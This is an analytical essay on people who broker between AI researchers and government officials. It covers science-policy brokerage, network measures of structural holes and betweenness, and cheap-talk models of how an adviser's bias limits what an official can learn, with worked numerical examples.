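# Brokers between AI research and government: trust, accuracy and interests

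## The people who work in both AI research and government

The researchers who build and study the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems work mostly for companies and universities. The officials, legislators and staff who buy those systems, fund research on them or write rules for them come mostly from other fields. A few people know both kinds of work well, and each group learns much of what it knows about the other through them.

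In studies of organisations and of science advice, a *broker* (also called a "boundary spanner" or "knowledge broker") is a person or body through whom two otherwise weakly connected groups exchange information. A broker bridges a *structural hole*, the sociologists' term for a gap between groups whose members have few or no direct ties to each other. A broker may also have a *conflict of interest*, a private or institutional stake that could bias the advice, whether or not it does.

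In 2013, the US House of Representatives was about to vote on a bill on sharing cyber-threat information, and Travis Moore, who worked for Representative Henry Waxman, needed to know what it would mean for a company or a government department to anonymise data. Moore (2021), in *Travis Moore's Written Testimony before Congress*, recalled that he looked for a colleague on Capitol Hill who could explain it, found nobody, and went to a technology company's lobbyist. The lobbyist's employer may well have had a stake in the vote. Nothing in Moore's account suggests that the explanation was wrong, but he was badly placed to check it because he didn't know the subject. He later founded TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in congressional offices.

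### What separates the two communities

The literature on science advice usually describes scientists as slower than officials. *Knowledge Brokers at the Science-Policy interface*, a paper by Bortolus, Hewitt and colleagues about biosecurity and environmental policy, describes researchers who need years to finish a study and policymakers who want an answer quickly. In AI, government can also be the slower side. US agencies begin to prepare a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, and according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a pilot project that an agency launches today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Legislators, meanwhile, are not waiting for researchers or agencies. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer, counts 1,346 AI bills that year across 48 US states.

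Vocabulary is a subtler obstacle, because an official phrase that looks like ordinary description can determine which rules apply. The Biden administration required federal agencies to give extra detail about AI systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The Trump administration's version covers systems that are "the principal basis" for them. An engineer could easily think the two phrases mean roughly the same thing. When Brookings matched the agencies' inventories for 2024 and 2025, it found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system did not form the principal basis of a decision, which could be true without any change to the software.

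Harvard's Belfer Center reports that many people with scientific and technical training think others would see policy work as a waste of their degree, and that it would do little to help them get private-sector jobs. AI companies also offer salaries and stock that Congress cannot match. Technologists who join an agency find a risk-averse hierarchy, and Brookings observes that even talented technologists may fall back on conventional methods without a supportive superior.

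Companies also guard the details of how they train their models, and governments classify what they know about threats. Security clearances slow federal hiring, and in 2021 Moore was still asking Congress to let members' offices sponsor clearances for fellows. Secrecy matters more for brokers than for most professions, because someone with access to both kinds of secrets may know things that nobody else is free to compare.

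Researchers and policymakers also differ over how much evidence is enough. According to Bortolus and colleagues, researchers prize sound and comprehensive theory, while policymakers look for evidence they can understand and apply to the problem in front of them. A journal reviewer can ask for another experiment, but a legislator may have to vote before one can be done. Gluckman, Bardsley and Kaiser point out in *Brokerage at the science–policy interface* that policy also depends on cost, diplomacy, social effects and politics, so even complete evidence would leave much undecided. An official who sets a finding aside for one of those reasons has not necessarily misunderstood it, though the researcher may think so.

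### What fluency in both worlds consists of

Boswell and Giles (2021), in *Lighting the way?*, a short essay on British universities, write that a boundary spanner needs to understand each side's incentives, unwritten rules and jargon, and to have contacts on both sides. In AI policy, this mostly means being able to judge a technical claim and knowing which office can act on it, and when.

When a company reports that its new model has passed a safety test, a person who can judge the claim will ask what the test measured, whether the model had seen the questions during training, and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. This takes less expertise than building the model. The training programmes for congressional staff, as Transformer describes them, aim for about this level, so that staff can ask the right questions, recognise a doubtful answer, and notice when a claim that sounds neutral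 rests on a political position. Moore similarly told The Fulcrum, a US news site, that legislators without technical expertise find it hard to know when a witness at an oversight hearing is stonewalling them.

Knowing where to take the claim is a separate skill. A weakness in the test might matter to the agency that sets testing standards, the committee drafting a bill or the people who write the budget, and each can use the information only at certain times. A researcher has to propose a new federal testing programme well over a year before the fiscal year in which it would be funded. Requests from government need just as much work. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that staff come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Somebody has to turn that into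 a question that evidence could help answer.

People often understand the engineering or how government works, but not both. A good engineer who does not know the government's calendar may send accurate memos to the wrong office. A well-connected adviser who cannot judge the engineering is probably worse, because their errors reach the right office.

### Routes into the position

A funded fellow spends a year or two in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank through an outside programme such as the Horizon Fellowship, which Binghamton University advertises to students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A seconded academic takes a temporary government post, in the United States often under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the home institution may keep paying their salary. A laboratory researcher leaves to join an agency. The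 British government made this easier by exempting its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from the usual civil service pay limits. An investor-adviser comes from venture capital or business to advise a president or minister, as David Sacks did in the second Trump administration. A former official takes a job at an AI laboratory, explains government to it, and may represent it to former colleagues. A scientist who chairs an expert panel combines many researchers' findings into one account for governments, usually while keeping a university post.

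These routes differ most in who pays and where the person expects to work next. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when the fellows stay in government. But in comments to Transformer, he also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

### How few there are

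Nobody seems to keep a register of brokers. In 2021 Moore told Congress that there was no comprehensive list even of the fellowship programmes that place people in its offices. The available counts are therefore partial, and each covers a different route into the role.

The firmest evidence concerns new doctoral graduates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 1.96% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada took government jobs in 2024, up from 0.7% in 2021. These percentages represent few people. Subtracting the graduates who went to industry and universities from the totals in the report's chart leaves nine people for 2024 and two for 2021. The total for 2010 through 2024 is 77.

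These numbers come from the Taulbee Survey of university departments, run by the Computing Research Association, a body for computing researchers. According to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, overall response rates since 2004 have ranged from 61% to 83%, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. The survey also covers only new graduates, so it misses researchers who move to an agency after ten years at a company. It would also include graduates who take government research posts and never speak to a policymaker.

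Lack of interest is only part of the reason so few people with AI doctorates take government jobs. In a survey of them by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 31% said that they would consider a government job, against 68% for a large company and 75% for academia. Saying so commits them to nothing, and the figure is only loosely comparable with the 2% who take one. But Moore also reported 865 applications to his programmes in a single year, some from people willing to give up six figures in pay. Slow hiring, low salaries and limited room for promotion, which Brookings lists as barriers in the federal agencies, seem to matter at least as much as lack of interest.

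The figure for Congress is much less reliable. Moore estimated in 2021 that fewer than twenty of its nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background and training in technology. He called this his best estimate but gave no method, and he runs an organisation whose case for support depends on the shortage. The number is also five years old. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 former fellows, out of 130 placed, who have taken permanent congressional jobs, five of them in 2025. Some of the 35 will have left since, but the total is probably above twenty now.

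Staff can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO's science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, according to Transformer, and GAO reports over 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. The team covers every field of science, so AI is only part of its work. Congressional staff wanted this kind of help well before the current wave of AI legislation. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, and 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

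Fellowships add a few dozen people a year. TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to place 20 in the next round (TechCongress, 2025). It placed 15 in January 2026, and Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* gives a total of nearly 140 since 2015. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has had more than 80 fellows since 2022 and a further 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The two programmes together add about fifty new fellows in 2026.

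Both organisations count their own placements, and neither count is limited to AI experts. Horizon's total includes biotechnology fellows and posts at think tanks. Khan explains that TechCongress once looked for people with scientific or technical degrees or experience, and has since widened its definition of a technologist to include journalists, geneticists and economists. Fifty is best read as an upper limit on the number of people the two programmes added in AI that year.

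Brookings looked at job advertisements and found that federal agencies posted 318 technical listings mentioning AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026. Not every listing leads to a hire, and many of these jobs involve building or managing AI systems, not advising on policy. Data from outside the United States are even more limited. Transformer mentions a Canadian group of about a dozen experts that reports regularly to policymakers.

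### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The word "broker" describes a person's position, not how they behave in it. The usual starting point for discussing conduct is *The Honest Broker* (2007) by the political scientist Roger Pielke, which sorts scientists into four idealised roles. Suppose a legislative committee is considering whether to make developers test AI models before release. The "pure scientist" publishes research and has no dealings with the committee. The "science arbiter" only answers factual questions, such as how reliably current tests detect a certain capability. The "issue advocate" argues for or against compulsory testing, which narrows the range of choice. The "honest broker" sets out or widens the range of options, such as compulsory tests, voluntary tests, legal liability after harm occurs or no new rule, gives the evidence on each, and leaves the choice to the committee.

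Pielke later described another figure, the stealth advocate, who pursues a hidden agenda while appearing only to communicate science. Gluckman and colleagues call open advocacy a very proper function for scientists, within limits, and credit it with moving climate policy forward. But they object to advocacy by a person whose institutional job is to advise.

Critics of the distinction reply that no one who selects evidence is neutral. Gluckman and colleagues accept this premise. They write that values enter in the choice of a question, in the way it is studied, and in the gap between findings and conclusions. For example, testers may find that an AI model gives dangerous help in two trials out of forty. Whether they conclude that it is unsafe depends partly on how they weigh a missed danger against a false alarm, which they can't determine by measuring the model. Drawing up a list of options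 also involves selection. The honest broker in the example offered the committee four options, which did not include a ban on the models.

The best reply is to give up the claim to neutrality. Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues (2018), a group of practitioners from environmental policy, say plainly in *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* that boundary spanners are not value-free. They aim to identify the values at work in a process, including their own and those of the scientists, make them explicit, and offer more than one option. Honest brokerage then becomes something an adviser can do better or worse.

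This seems right, but the support for it is thin. Bednarek and colleagues were reflecting on their own line of work at a workshop, and Boswell and Giles remark that university brokers in Britain do little rigorous evaluation of their work. More importantly, even when an adviser is open about their values, an official may not know everything the adviser left out. An official with several independent advisers can compare their lists and notice that one omits the ban, which an official with a single adviser cannot do.

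A good deal of AI policy gets made while officials and researchers know each other mainly through a few brokers who work in both fields. This raises questions about trust, accuracy and interests. Do officials and researchers come to trust one another, or only the broker? Do claims about what AI systems can do keep their caveats when the broker passes them on? Does the advice change when the broker owns shares, draws a salary from an interested institution or believes strongly in a cause, and could the person receiving it tell?

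## Network theory: what it means to be the only link between two groups

Sociologists who study networks draw each person in a community as a point and put a line between any two people who talk to each other. The drawing leaves out what they talk about and whether any of it is true, but it is enough to work out who can learn from whom, how much of the contact between two groups depends on one person, and who could check what that person says.

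### Structural holes and the constraint measure

Ronald Burt, the sociologist who developed the theory of structural holes, argues in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004) that opinion and behaviour vary less within groups than between them, because people who talk mostly to each other come to share opinions and habits. He argues that someone with contacts in several groups therefore knows of more alternatives. Suppose a congressional committee has argued for months about a question that could be settled by a test engineers at an AI laboratory consider routine. A staff member who once worked at the laboratory may be the only person who knows about both the argument and the test.

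A broker also tends to hear things early, and can carry information from where everyone has it to where it is scarce. Burt (2015) writes in *Reinforced structural holes*, "The broker learns something here, and sells it to his advantage over there." None of this requires the two sides to meet.

Burt's index of *constraint* measures how far a person lacks access to structural holes. In the form that igraph, a software package for network analysis, uses, the constraint on person i is:

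c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here j stands for each of i's contacts, and p_ij is the share of i's total contact that goes to j. The inner sum adds up the indirect routes to j through every other contact q, multiplying the share of i's contact that goes to q by the share of q's contact that goes to j. Squaring the total of the direct share and the inner sum gives extra weight to any contact i would find hard to avoid.

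Suppose an official has just two outside contacts, an engineer and a professor, and divides her time equally between them, so that each has a share of 0.5. If the engineer and the professor do not know each other, there are no indirect routes, and her constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Now suppose they are friends, and each of them divides their time equally between the other and the official. Half of the official's contact goes to the professor and half of the professor's goes to the engineer, which adds an indirect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the engineer's share. The engineer's term becomes (0.5 + 0.25)² = 0.5625. The professor's is the same, and the official's constraint rises to 1.125. (Burt notes that the index can pass 1 in very small, dense networks, and he rounds such scores down to 1.)

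The friends probably tell the official much the same things, and she can't quarrel with one without the other hearing about it. This puts her at a disadvantage as a broker, and Burt cites many studies in which people with access to structural holes earn more and win promotion sooner. But the index measures advantage to the broker. The contacts of an adviser with low constraint cannot easily combine to hold the adviser to account, and the people receiving the advice might not welcome that.

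### Counting the paths through a broker

Another measure, *betweenness*, comes closer to capturing the risk of relying on one person. It counts the shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. If several paths between two people tie for shortest, each counts as an equal fraction.

In a hypothetical network, ten researchers all know each other, and so do ten officials. No researcher knows any official, but one broker knows all twenty people. The only shortest path between each of the 10 × 10 = 100 researcher-official pairs runs through the broker, so the broker's betweenness is 100. If a second broker arrives with the same twenty ties, each pair has two equally short paths, so each broker scores 50.

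When the sole broker leaves, all 100 cross-group paths disappear. Researchers and officials can still talk within their own groups, so the loss may not be obvious to either group. If there are two brokers and one leaves, all 100 pairs still have a path of the same length. Adding a second broker only halves the first one's share of the paths, but it ends the groups' dependence on that person.

Brokers in AI policy often leave because fellowships are short, and ties between groups can also lapse without anyone resigning. A successor has to make twenty acquaintances and learn things the predecessor may never have written down, such as which researcher exaggerates and which official can get something done. If the departing broker takes a job at an AI company, the ties may all survive, but the officials' contact now has a different employer.

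A second broker also adds less than a count of paths would suggest if both brokers get their information from the same source. Two advisers who trained on the same programme and rely on the same laboratory contact count as separate paths, but both would repeat that contact's mistake.

In this example, constraint hardly changes when the gap between the two groups closes. While the two groups are strangers, the broker's constraint is about 0.18. If every researcher got to know every official, the broker's betweenness would fall from 100 to zero, but constraint would rise only to 0.19. Constraint depends far more on the number of contacts. A person with two contacts always scores at least 0.5, whether or not those contacts know each other.

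Johnson and Sasson (2026) show that this is a general problem. In *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* they split the constraint index into its components and calculated them for more than 80,000 simulated networks. Differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their attention among them. Whether the contacts knew each other explained almost none of the variation. When they repeated Burt's 2008 study of American industries, 81% of the variation in constraint came from the number and concentration of trading relationships, and 10% from ties among the trading partners. In data on investment banks, a simple index of concentration correlated at 0.992 with constraint.

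Johnson and Sasson take no position on whether Burt's theory is right, but their result means that many studies cited as evidence that brokers are rewarded may show only that people with many contacts are rewarded. Burt's 2015 study of bankers and supply-chain managers found that betweenness and a count of non-overlapping contacts were also associated with achievement, so the association is not limited to one index. But Johnson and Sasson warn that other structural measures may also depend on the number of contacts. The dispute is about who gets promoted and does not affect the count of 100 lost paths.

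### Five roles for a broker

So far the broker has belonged to neither group. Gould and Fernandez (1989) put everyone, including the broker, into groups and identify five possible arrangements, depending on which groups the source, broker and recipient of a message belong to. The examples below are invented.

| Role | Arrangement | Example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Source, broker and recipient all belong to one group | An official at a science agency passes a colleague's test results to an official at the defence department |
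| Gatekeeper | An outsider is the source; broker and recipient share a group | A congressional staff member reads what AI companies send and decides what the legislator should see |
| Representative | Source and broker share a group; the recipient is an outsider | A company's researcher explains its safety tests to a ministry |
| Itinerant | Source and recipient share a group; the broker is an outsider | A professor who advises two ministries tells one what the other learned from a pilot project |
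| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A think-tank fellow brings a university researcher's finding to a legislator |

Some textbooks, including LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, call the itinerant broker a consultant. One person can fill several of these roles in a week. A legislator's staff member is a gatekeeper when she filters company reports for the legislator, and a representative when she calls the company to explain what the legislator wants.

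A bad gatekeeper leaves their own side ignorant, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a representative's listeners at least know which side the speaker comes from and can allow for bias.

A broker's role depends on how the analyst draws the groups, though, and the groups are hard to draw for many brokers in AI policy. An academic on temporary assignment to a US agency, still paid by her university, might tell the agency about a colleague's research. She is a gatekeeper if she counts as an official and a representative if she counts as an academic, even though her words and contacts are the same. Two officials in the same meeting might place her differently, and so give different weight to what she tells them, without ever discussing it. Much of the argument over a broker's conflict of interest is about which group the broker belongs to, but the formal scheme takes group membership as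 given.

### Keeping the two sides apart, or introducing them

A broker who links two groups can try to keep them apart. The sociologist Georg Simmel called someone who benefits from the separation of two others the *tertius gaudens*, or "third who rejoices". In *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, Obstfeld (2005) contrasts this figure, who can play people off against each other, with the *tertius iungens*, or "third who joins". The joiner introduces strangers, or finds new ways for people who already know each other to work together.

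In the example of ten researchers and ten officials, introducing one researcher to one official lowers the broker's betweenness from 100 to 90. Those two no longer need an intermediary, so the broker loses all credit for that pair. Each can also reach the other's nine colleagues through their new acquaintance, which is as short a route as going through the broker, so the broker gets half credit for those 18 pairs. The broker keeps full credit for the other 81.

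The benefit to everyone else is much larger than ten points. If the broker then leaves, all 100 pairs still have some path between them, so a researcher with something urgent to report can reach government. Most of these paths are poor, since 81 pairs depend on a chain of two people, either of whom might leave out a caveat. The two who met have also become the new bottleneck.

A consultant who sells access to officials has an obvious reason not to introduce clients to them directly. A fellow whose placement ends in the summer loses very little by making introductions, and may want the contacts to last after they leave. Longer relationships also seem to encourage introductions. In *How Do Brokers Broker?*, a study of email exchanges, Quintane and Carnabuci (2016) found that brokers sometimes passed information between people and sometimes put them directly in touch, and that they did the latter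 more often when working through long-term ties. The email records show who wrote to whom, but not why the brokers acted as they did.

Whether a broker joins two sides or keeps them apart does not determine whether the broker is a good one. Some brokers keep two sides apart because one side has shared secrets on that condition, or because an engineer with no experience of politics would waste an official's only free half-hour. An introduction can also serve an interest. A lobbyist who arranges for a senator to meet a chief executive is a joiner in Obstfeld's sense. And if an adviser introduces an official to three researchers who all share the adviser's views, the official gains three direct contacts but still hears only one opinion.

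### Trust when nobody can compare accounts

Network theorists explain trust largely through *closure*, the condition in which a person's contacts also know each other. Suppose an adviser tells an official that a company's new model cannot write working malicious software. If the official also knows the adviser's contact on the company's testing team, she can call and ask. The adviser knows this and so has a reason to get the claim right. An adviser caught in a lie would probably lose both contacts, because each would tell the other.

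An official on one side of a structural hole has no contact on the other side who can check what the adviser tells her. She may not notice this, since she has nine colleagues to consult. If the adviser has told them different stories, the officials will find out when they compare notes. But if the adviser has told all ten the same wrong thing, comparing notes will make them more confident of it, because each hears it confirmed by nine apparently independent people. Closure among the officials therefore protects them against a broker who is inconsistent, but they need a tie to the research side to catch an error the broker repeats to everyone.

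Burt calls a hole like this "reinforced", because the people on each side have close ties among themselves and none across the gap. By his measure, in groups of ten, the hole between any researcher and any official is 90% reinforced. He expects information that crosses such a hole to be more novel, and so potentially more valuable. He also expects it to be harder to get across, partly because closed groups tell stories about outsiders that become stereotypes.

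Those stereotypes can attach to the broker. To understand officials well, an AI researcher has to spend a lot of time with them and pick up some of their habits. Former colleagues may then wonder whether the researcher is telling a regulator about their weaknesses, while officials may suspect the same person of playing down the risks to protect the laboratories. Either suspicion could be unfair, but because the groups have no other link, it is hard for them to check the broker's claims or good faith.

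Some evidence suggests that people trust go-betweens anyway. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a 2013 systematic review, includes one study of trust and brokerage, by Luo. In Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms, others saw people in go-between positions in advice networks as more trustworthy. Luo had also expected these go-betweens to raise cooperation and general trust in the company, but the data did not support that. If the same holds between researchers and governments, officials might come to trust the broker without trusting researchers any more than before, which would make the broker's departure even more harmful. But this was a single study of people who shared an employer, and colleagues may have chosen people they already trusted as go-betweens.

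According to the review, brokers also have a reason to behave well, since they would lose the benefits of their position if they were exposed as untrustworthy. This deters them less when exposure is less likely, and it is least likely when the broker is the only link between the two groups.

On Burt's account, a broker between two groups is unusually free. David Krackhardt, who studies networks in organisations, calls a tie between two people *Simmelian* if they also share a third contact; a clique consists of such ties. He argues that a broker with Simmelian ties to two cliques has to live by both sets of norms, and may be less free than an ordinary member of either. Researchers expect an adviser never to give a result without its uncertainty, while officials may expect a yes or a no. Burt accepts that brokers can face such conflicting demands, and says they can cope by keeping a low profile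 or by keeping the two affiliations apart in time or place.

By contrast, *When Do Haters Act?* (Greenberg, Liu and ten Brinke, 2024) suggests that only brokers mark down the peers they dislike. Many people dislike some of the colleagues they have to evaluate, but professional norms usually restrain them from acting on it. Brokers have more freedom to flout those norms.

Both accounts could be right, depending on whether both groups hear what the adviser says. An adviser who testifies at an open hearing has to satisfy the researchers and the officials at the same time, much as Krackhardt describes. In a private briefing, the adviser can give the officials the yes they want and later tell the researchers that the briefing included every caveat. Much advice on AI is confidential, so advisers may usually have this greater freedom.

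Brokerage tends not to last, partly because of suspicion and partly because of the temptation to go around the broker. Stovel, Golub and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, call it a fragile relationship and identify three mechanisms that can steady it. One is isolation, in which the broker stays socially apart from both groups and so has no friends on either side to favour. Another is capture, in which the broker becomes attached to one side. Capture can be stable because people know where the broker's loyalty lies. A registered lobbyist for an AI company is useful to a legislator in roughly this way. The third is organisational grafting, in which an organisation builds a formal role onto personal relationships. They think grafting may be the most stable arrangement and also the one that demands most from surrounding institutions. It directly addresses the loss of a sole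 broker, because an office can keep its files and introduce a successor before the old adviser leaves.

A stable broker can still give bad advice. A captured broker can last for years, and an institute can repeat an error for as long as it has funding. *Brokerage as a Process* (2014) distinguishes the structure in which two people connect only through a third from what the third person does there. Much of the network literature blurs the two. The broker may keep people apart, bring them together, or just pass information between them.

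Someone who only passes information along can still get it wrong. Suppose two advisers in two countries are each the only link between ten researchers and ten officials, and each has a betweenness of 100. One reports that a model gave dangerous help in two out of forty trials, and that the testers had switched off its safeguards. The other reports the two trials but doesn't mention the safeguards, perhaps because of a misunderstanding or because a client sells a competing model. The advisers' network diagrams are identical, so an official who wants to know which kind of adviser she has would need her own source among the researchers, or at least some idea of what the adviser stands to gain.

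## Models of advice: how an adviser's interests change what is learned

Even an official who knows what her adviser stands to gain must decide how much of the advice to believe, and the adviser, who can guess how she will decide, chooses his words accordingly. Economists study this with models of *cheap talk*, meaning advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that cannot be checked when it is given. The people in these models have simple aims and reason perfectly, so the models can show what follows from a conflict of interest under stated assumptions, but not how often real advisers behave that way.

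### One adviser with a known bias

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser learns a fact and sends a message to an official, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In the simplest version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the official must decide how much safety testing to require of AI developers, from 0 for none to 1 for the most anyone has proposed. The amount that best serves her goals is θ, which depends on technical facts that only the adviser knows. If she chooses y, her loss is (y − θ)², so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad for her as a miss of 0.1.

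The adviser's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants her to choose θ + b. The number b is his bias, which she knows. For example, he may own shares in a company that sells tests and want her to require 0.1 more than is right for her.

If she believed any number he gave her, he would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. She would expect that and subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.7, and so on. She can't trust any exact number, but she may be able to trust a vaguer report. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and she takes "low" to mean that θ is below 0.3. Her best choice is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When θ is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so he does not care which message he sends. He prefers to say "low" when θ is lower and "high" when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him.

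The same reasoning fixes the boundaries for any number of messages. At each boundary the adviser must be indifferent between the choices on either side, and with these losses that makes every interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so the largest number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which

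2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1 the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit.

An official with no advice would choose 0.5, and her expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Within an interval of length L the expected squared error is L²/12. With the cut at 0.3, her overall error is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. The same calculation for other biases gives:

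| Adviser's bias b | Most messages he can credibly distinguish | Official's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 |

At b = 0.25, the official and the adviser still agree about a good deal, and both want more testing when the facts call for it. But the official has no reason to believe anything the adviser tells her.

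The official allows for the adviser's bias, so on average she still requires the right amount of testing, but she gets less detailed information from him. The adviser loses too, because his expected loss is her error plus b². With b = 0.1, this is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could bind himself to tell the exact truth. An adviser in this position would therefore have a selfish reason to sell the shares.

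The adviser's "low" message is also more useful than his "high" message, because it narrows θ to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. An adviser who leans towards more testing therefore tells the official most when he says that little is needed.

All of this describes the best case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that every game of this sort also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the official ignores the adviser, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words mean nothing, she is right to ignore him. Two people could remain in this equilibrium even if their aims are fairly similar.

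### A broker between the expert and the official

The models so far assume that the adviser knows the facts firsthand. Many brokers in AI policy instead pass on what an engineer told them, and have interests of their own. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies such chains, where everyone involved may want to influence the final decision.

Their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) builds an example on the case above. An engineer with a bias of 0.1 says "low" or "high" to a broker with a bias of 0.8, who reports to the official. When the broker hears "low", the best guess for θ is 0.15, so the broker would like the official to choose 0.95. The official's two possible choices are 0.15 and 0.65, and 0.65 is much closer to 0.95, so the broker says "high" whatever the engineer said. The official learns to ignore the broker's report,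 and her error goes back up to 0.083.

A broker with a smaller bias does no harm. By the same arithmetic, any broker whose bias lies between −0.25 and 0.25 will pass on both messages faithfully. A broker with a bias of 0.2, twice the engineer's, would like to exaggerate slightly, but the engineer's report can only be "low" or "high". Changing "low" to "high" would exaggerate more than the broker wants.

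Ambrus and colleagues prove that if each person always responds to a given message in the same way, a chain of brokers can never improve on direct contact between expert and official, and a badly biased broker's position in the chain makes no difference. These results fail when a broker sometimes responds differently to the same message.

An engineer with a bias of 0.25 could tell the official nothing directly. If "low" meant a narrow range near zero, the official would respond by requiring almost no testing, so the engineer would never want to say it. With a broker between them who leans the other way, with a bias of −1/6, the formulas in the appendix give an equilibrium in which the engineer says "low" whenever θ is below 1/6. The broker always passes on "low", but also changes "high" to "low" one time in ten. Because the official knows this, she responds to "low" with 1/4 instead of 1/12,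 which is moderate enough for the engineer to be willing to say it. The broker's misreporting therefore reduces the official's expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.0625.

*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov 2010) shows that this case generalises. Whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator would serve the official as well as the best possible neutral one. The result establishes only that such a mediator exists, and gives no reason to think that the official's own broker has the right bias. An official who relied on this theorem to prefer a biased broker would need to know both the expert's bias and the broker's rather exactly.

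Two other papers consider how people choose intermediaries. Rasmusen (2008), in *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model*, finds that a biased party who uses an intermediary to collect and convey information does best when it cannot secretly pass its bias on to the intermediary. By that logic, a company that funds a policy institute would gain from giving up any private influence over what the institute reports, as long as officials could see that it had. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, studies how a manager should arrange who reports to whom, and finds that under simple conditions on the employees' biases, the best network has a single intermediary who speaks directly to the manager. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sole broker is always a mistake. But Migrow's manager designs the network herself, and few officials can design their network of contacts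 in AI research. The result also concerns how much information arrives, not what happens to the contacts when the intermediary takes another job.

### A second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, find that adding a second adviser can remedy the first one's bias, depending on which way the second is biased. In their model, both advisers know θ exactly and speak in turn, and the second hears what the first has said.

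In one of their examples both advisers want more than the official does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. Alone, the less biased adviser can distinguish four intervals, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.0083, and the more biased one can distinguish two, which leaves 0.0332. If each adviser thought he was the only one, the official could combine their reports and reduce the error to 0.0081. But if they know about each other and the official uses both reports, the lowest error she can get is 0.0247, about three times the error with the less biased adviser alone. The first adviser can exaggerate, expecting the second, who also wants a higher number, to go along with it. Krishna and Morgan conclude that an official with two advisers who lean the same way should listen only to the less biased one.

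Advisers who lean in opposite directions can check each other. Suppose one adviser wants less testing than the official does, and a second wants 0.1 more than she does. The official follows the first adviser's recommendation unless the second recommends at least 0.2 more than the first, in which case she follows the second's.

If the first adviser understates θ, the second will object, and the official will require more testing than if the first had told the truth. The second gains nothing by objecting to a truthful report. For example, when θ is 0.5, the second adviser would like 0.6, and the smallest objection the rule allows would get him 0.7, which is as far from what he wants as 0.5. So the official learns the exact value of θ if it is below 0.8. Above that point, the scale is too short for the threat of an objection to work, and she learns only that θ is in the top fifth. Her expected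 squared error is about 0.0007, whereas with the upward-leaning adviser alone it would be 0.031.

But if both advisers are extremists, with biases of at least 0.5 in opposite directions, neither will reveal anything, whether consulted alone or together. On the other hand, the published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), reports that the official may learn the truth whatever the situation is if the advisers can rebut each other. An adversarial hearing is closer to this arrangement than two private briefings are.

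Most real decisions have more than one part, which makes it easier to learn from biased advisers. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that an official who is uncertain about several things and has more than one adviser can usually learn everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose she must decide how much testing to require and how much public money to spend on it. A company's adviser wants less testing but does not care about the budget. A professor wants a bigger budget but does not care how much testing is required. She can ask the company's adviser about the budget and the professor about the testing, and neither has a reason to mislead her.

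In general, the official looks for the part of the decision on which each adviser's interests do not conflict with hers. For quadratic losses and simultaneous reports, an earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition, that the advisers' ideal points are linearly independent. In two dimensions, this means that the advisers must not want to move the official's decision along the same line. Two company advisers who both want less testing and a smaller budget, in the same proportions, fail the condition. So do two advisers who want to move the decision in exactly opposite directions. The official needs advisers with different concerns here, and choosing one from each side of a dispute may not provide that.

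### Several brokers from one circle

Even unbiased advisers make mistakes. When an official consults several advisers, their mistakes cancel out less if they make the same ones.

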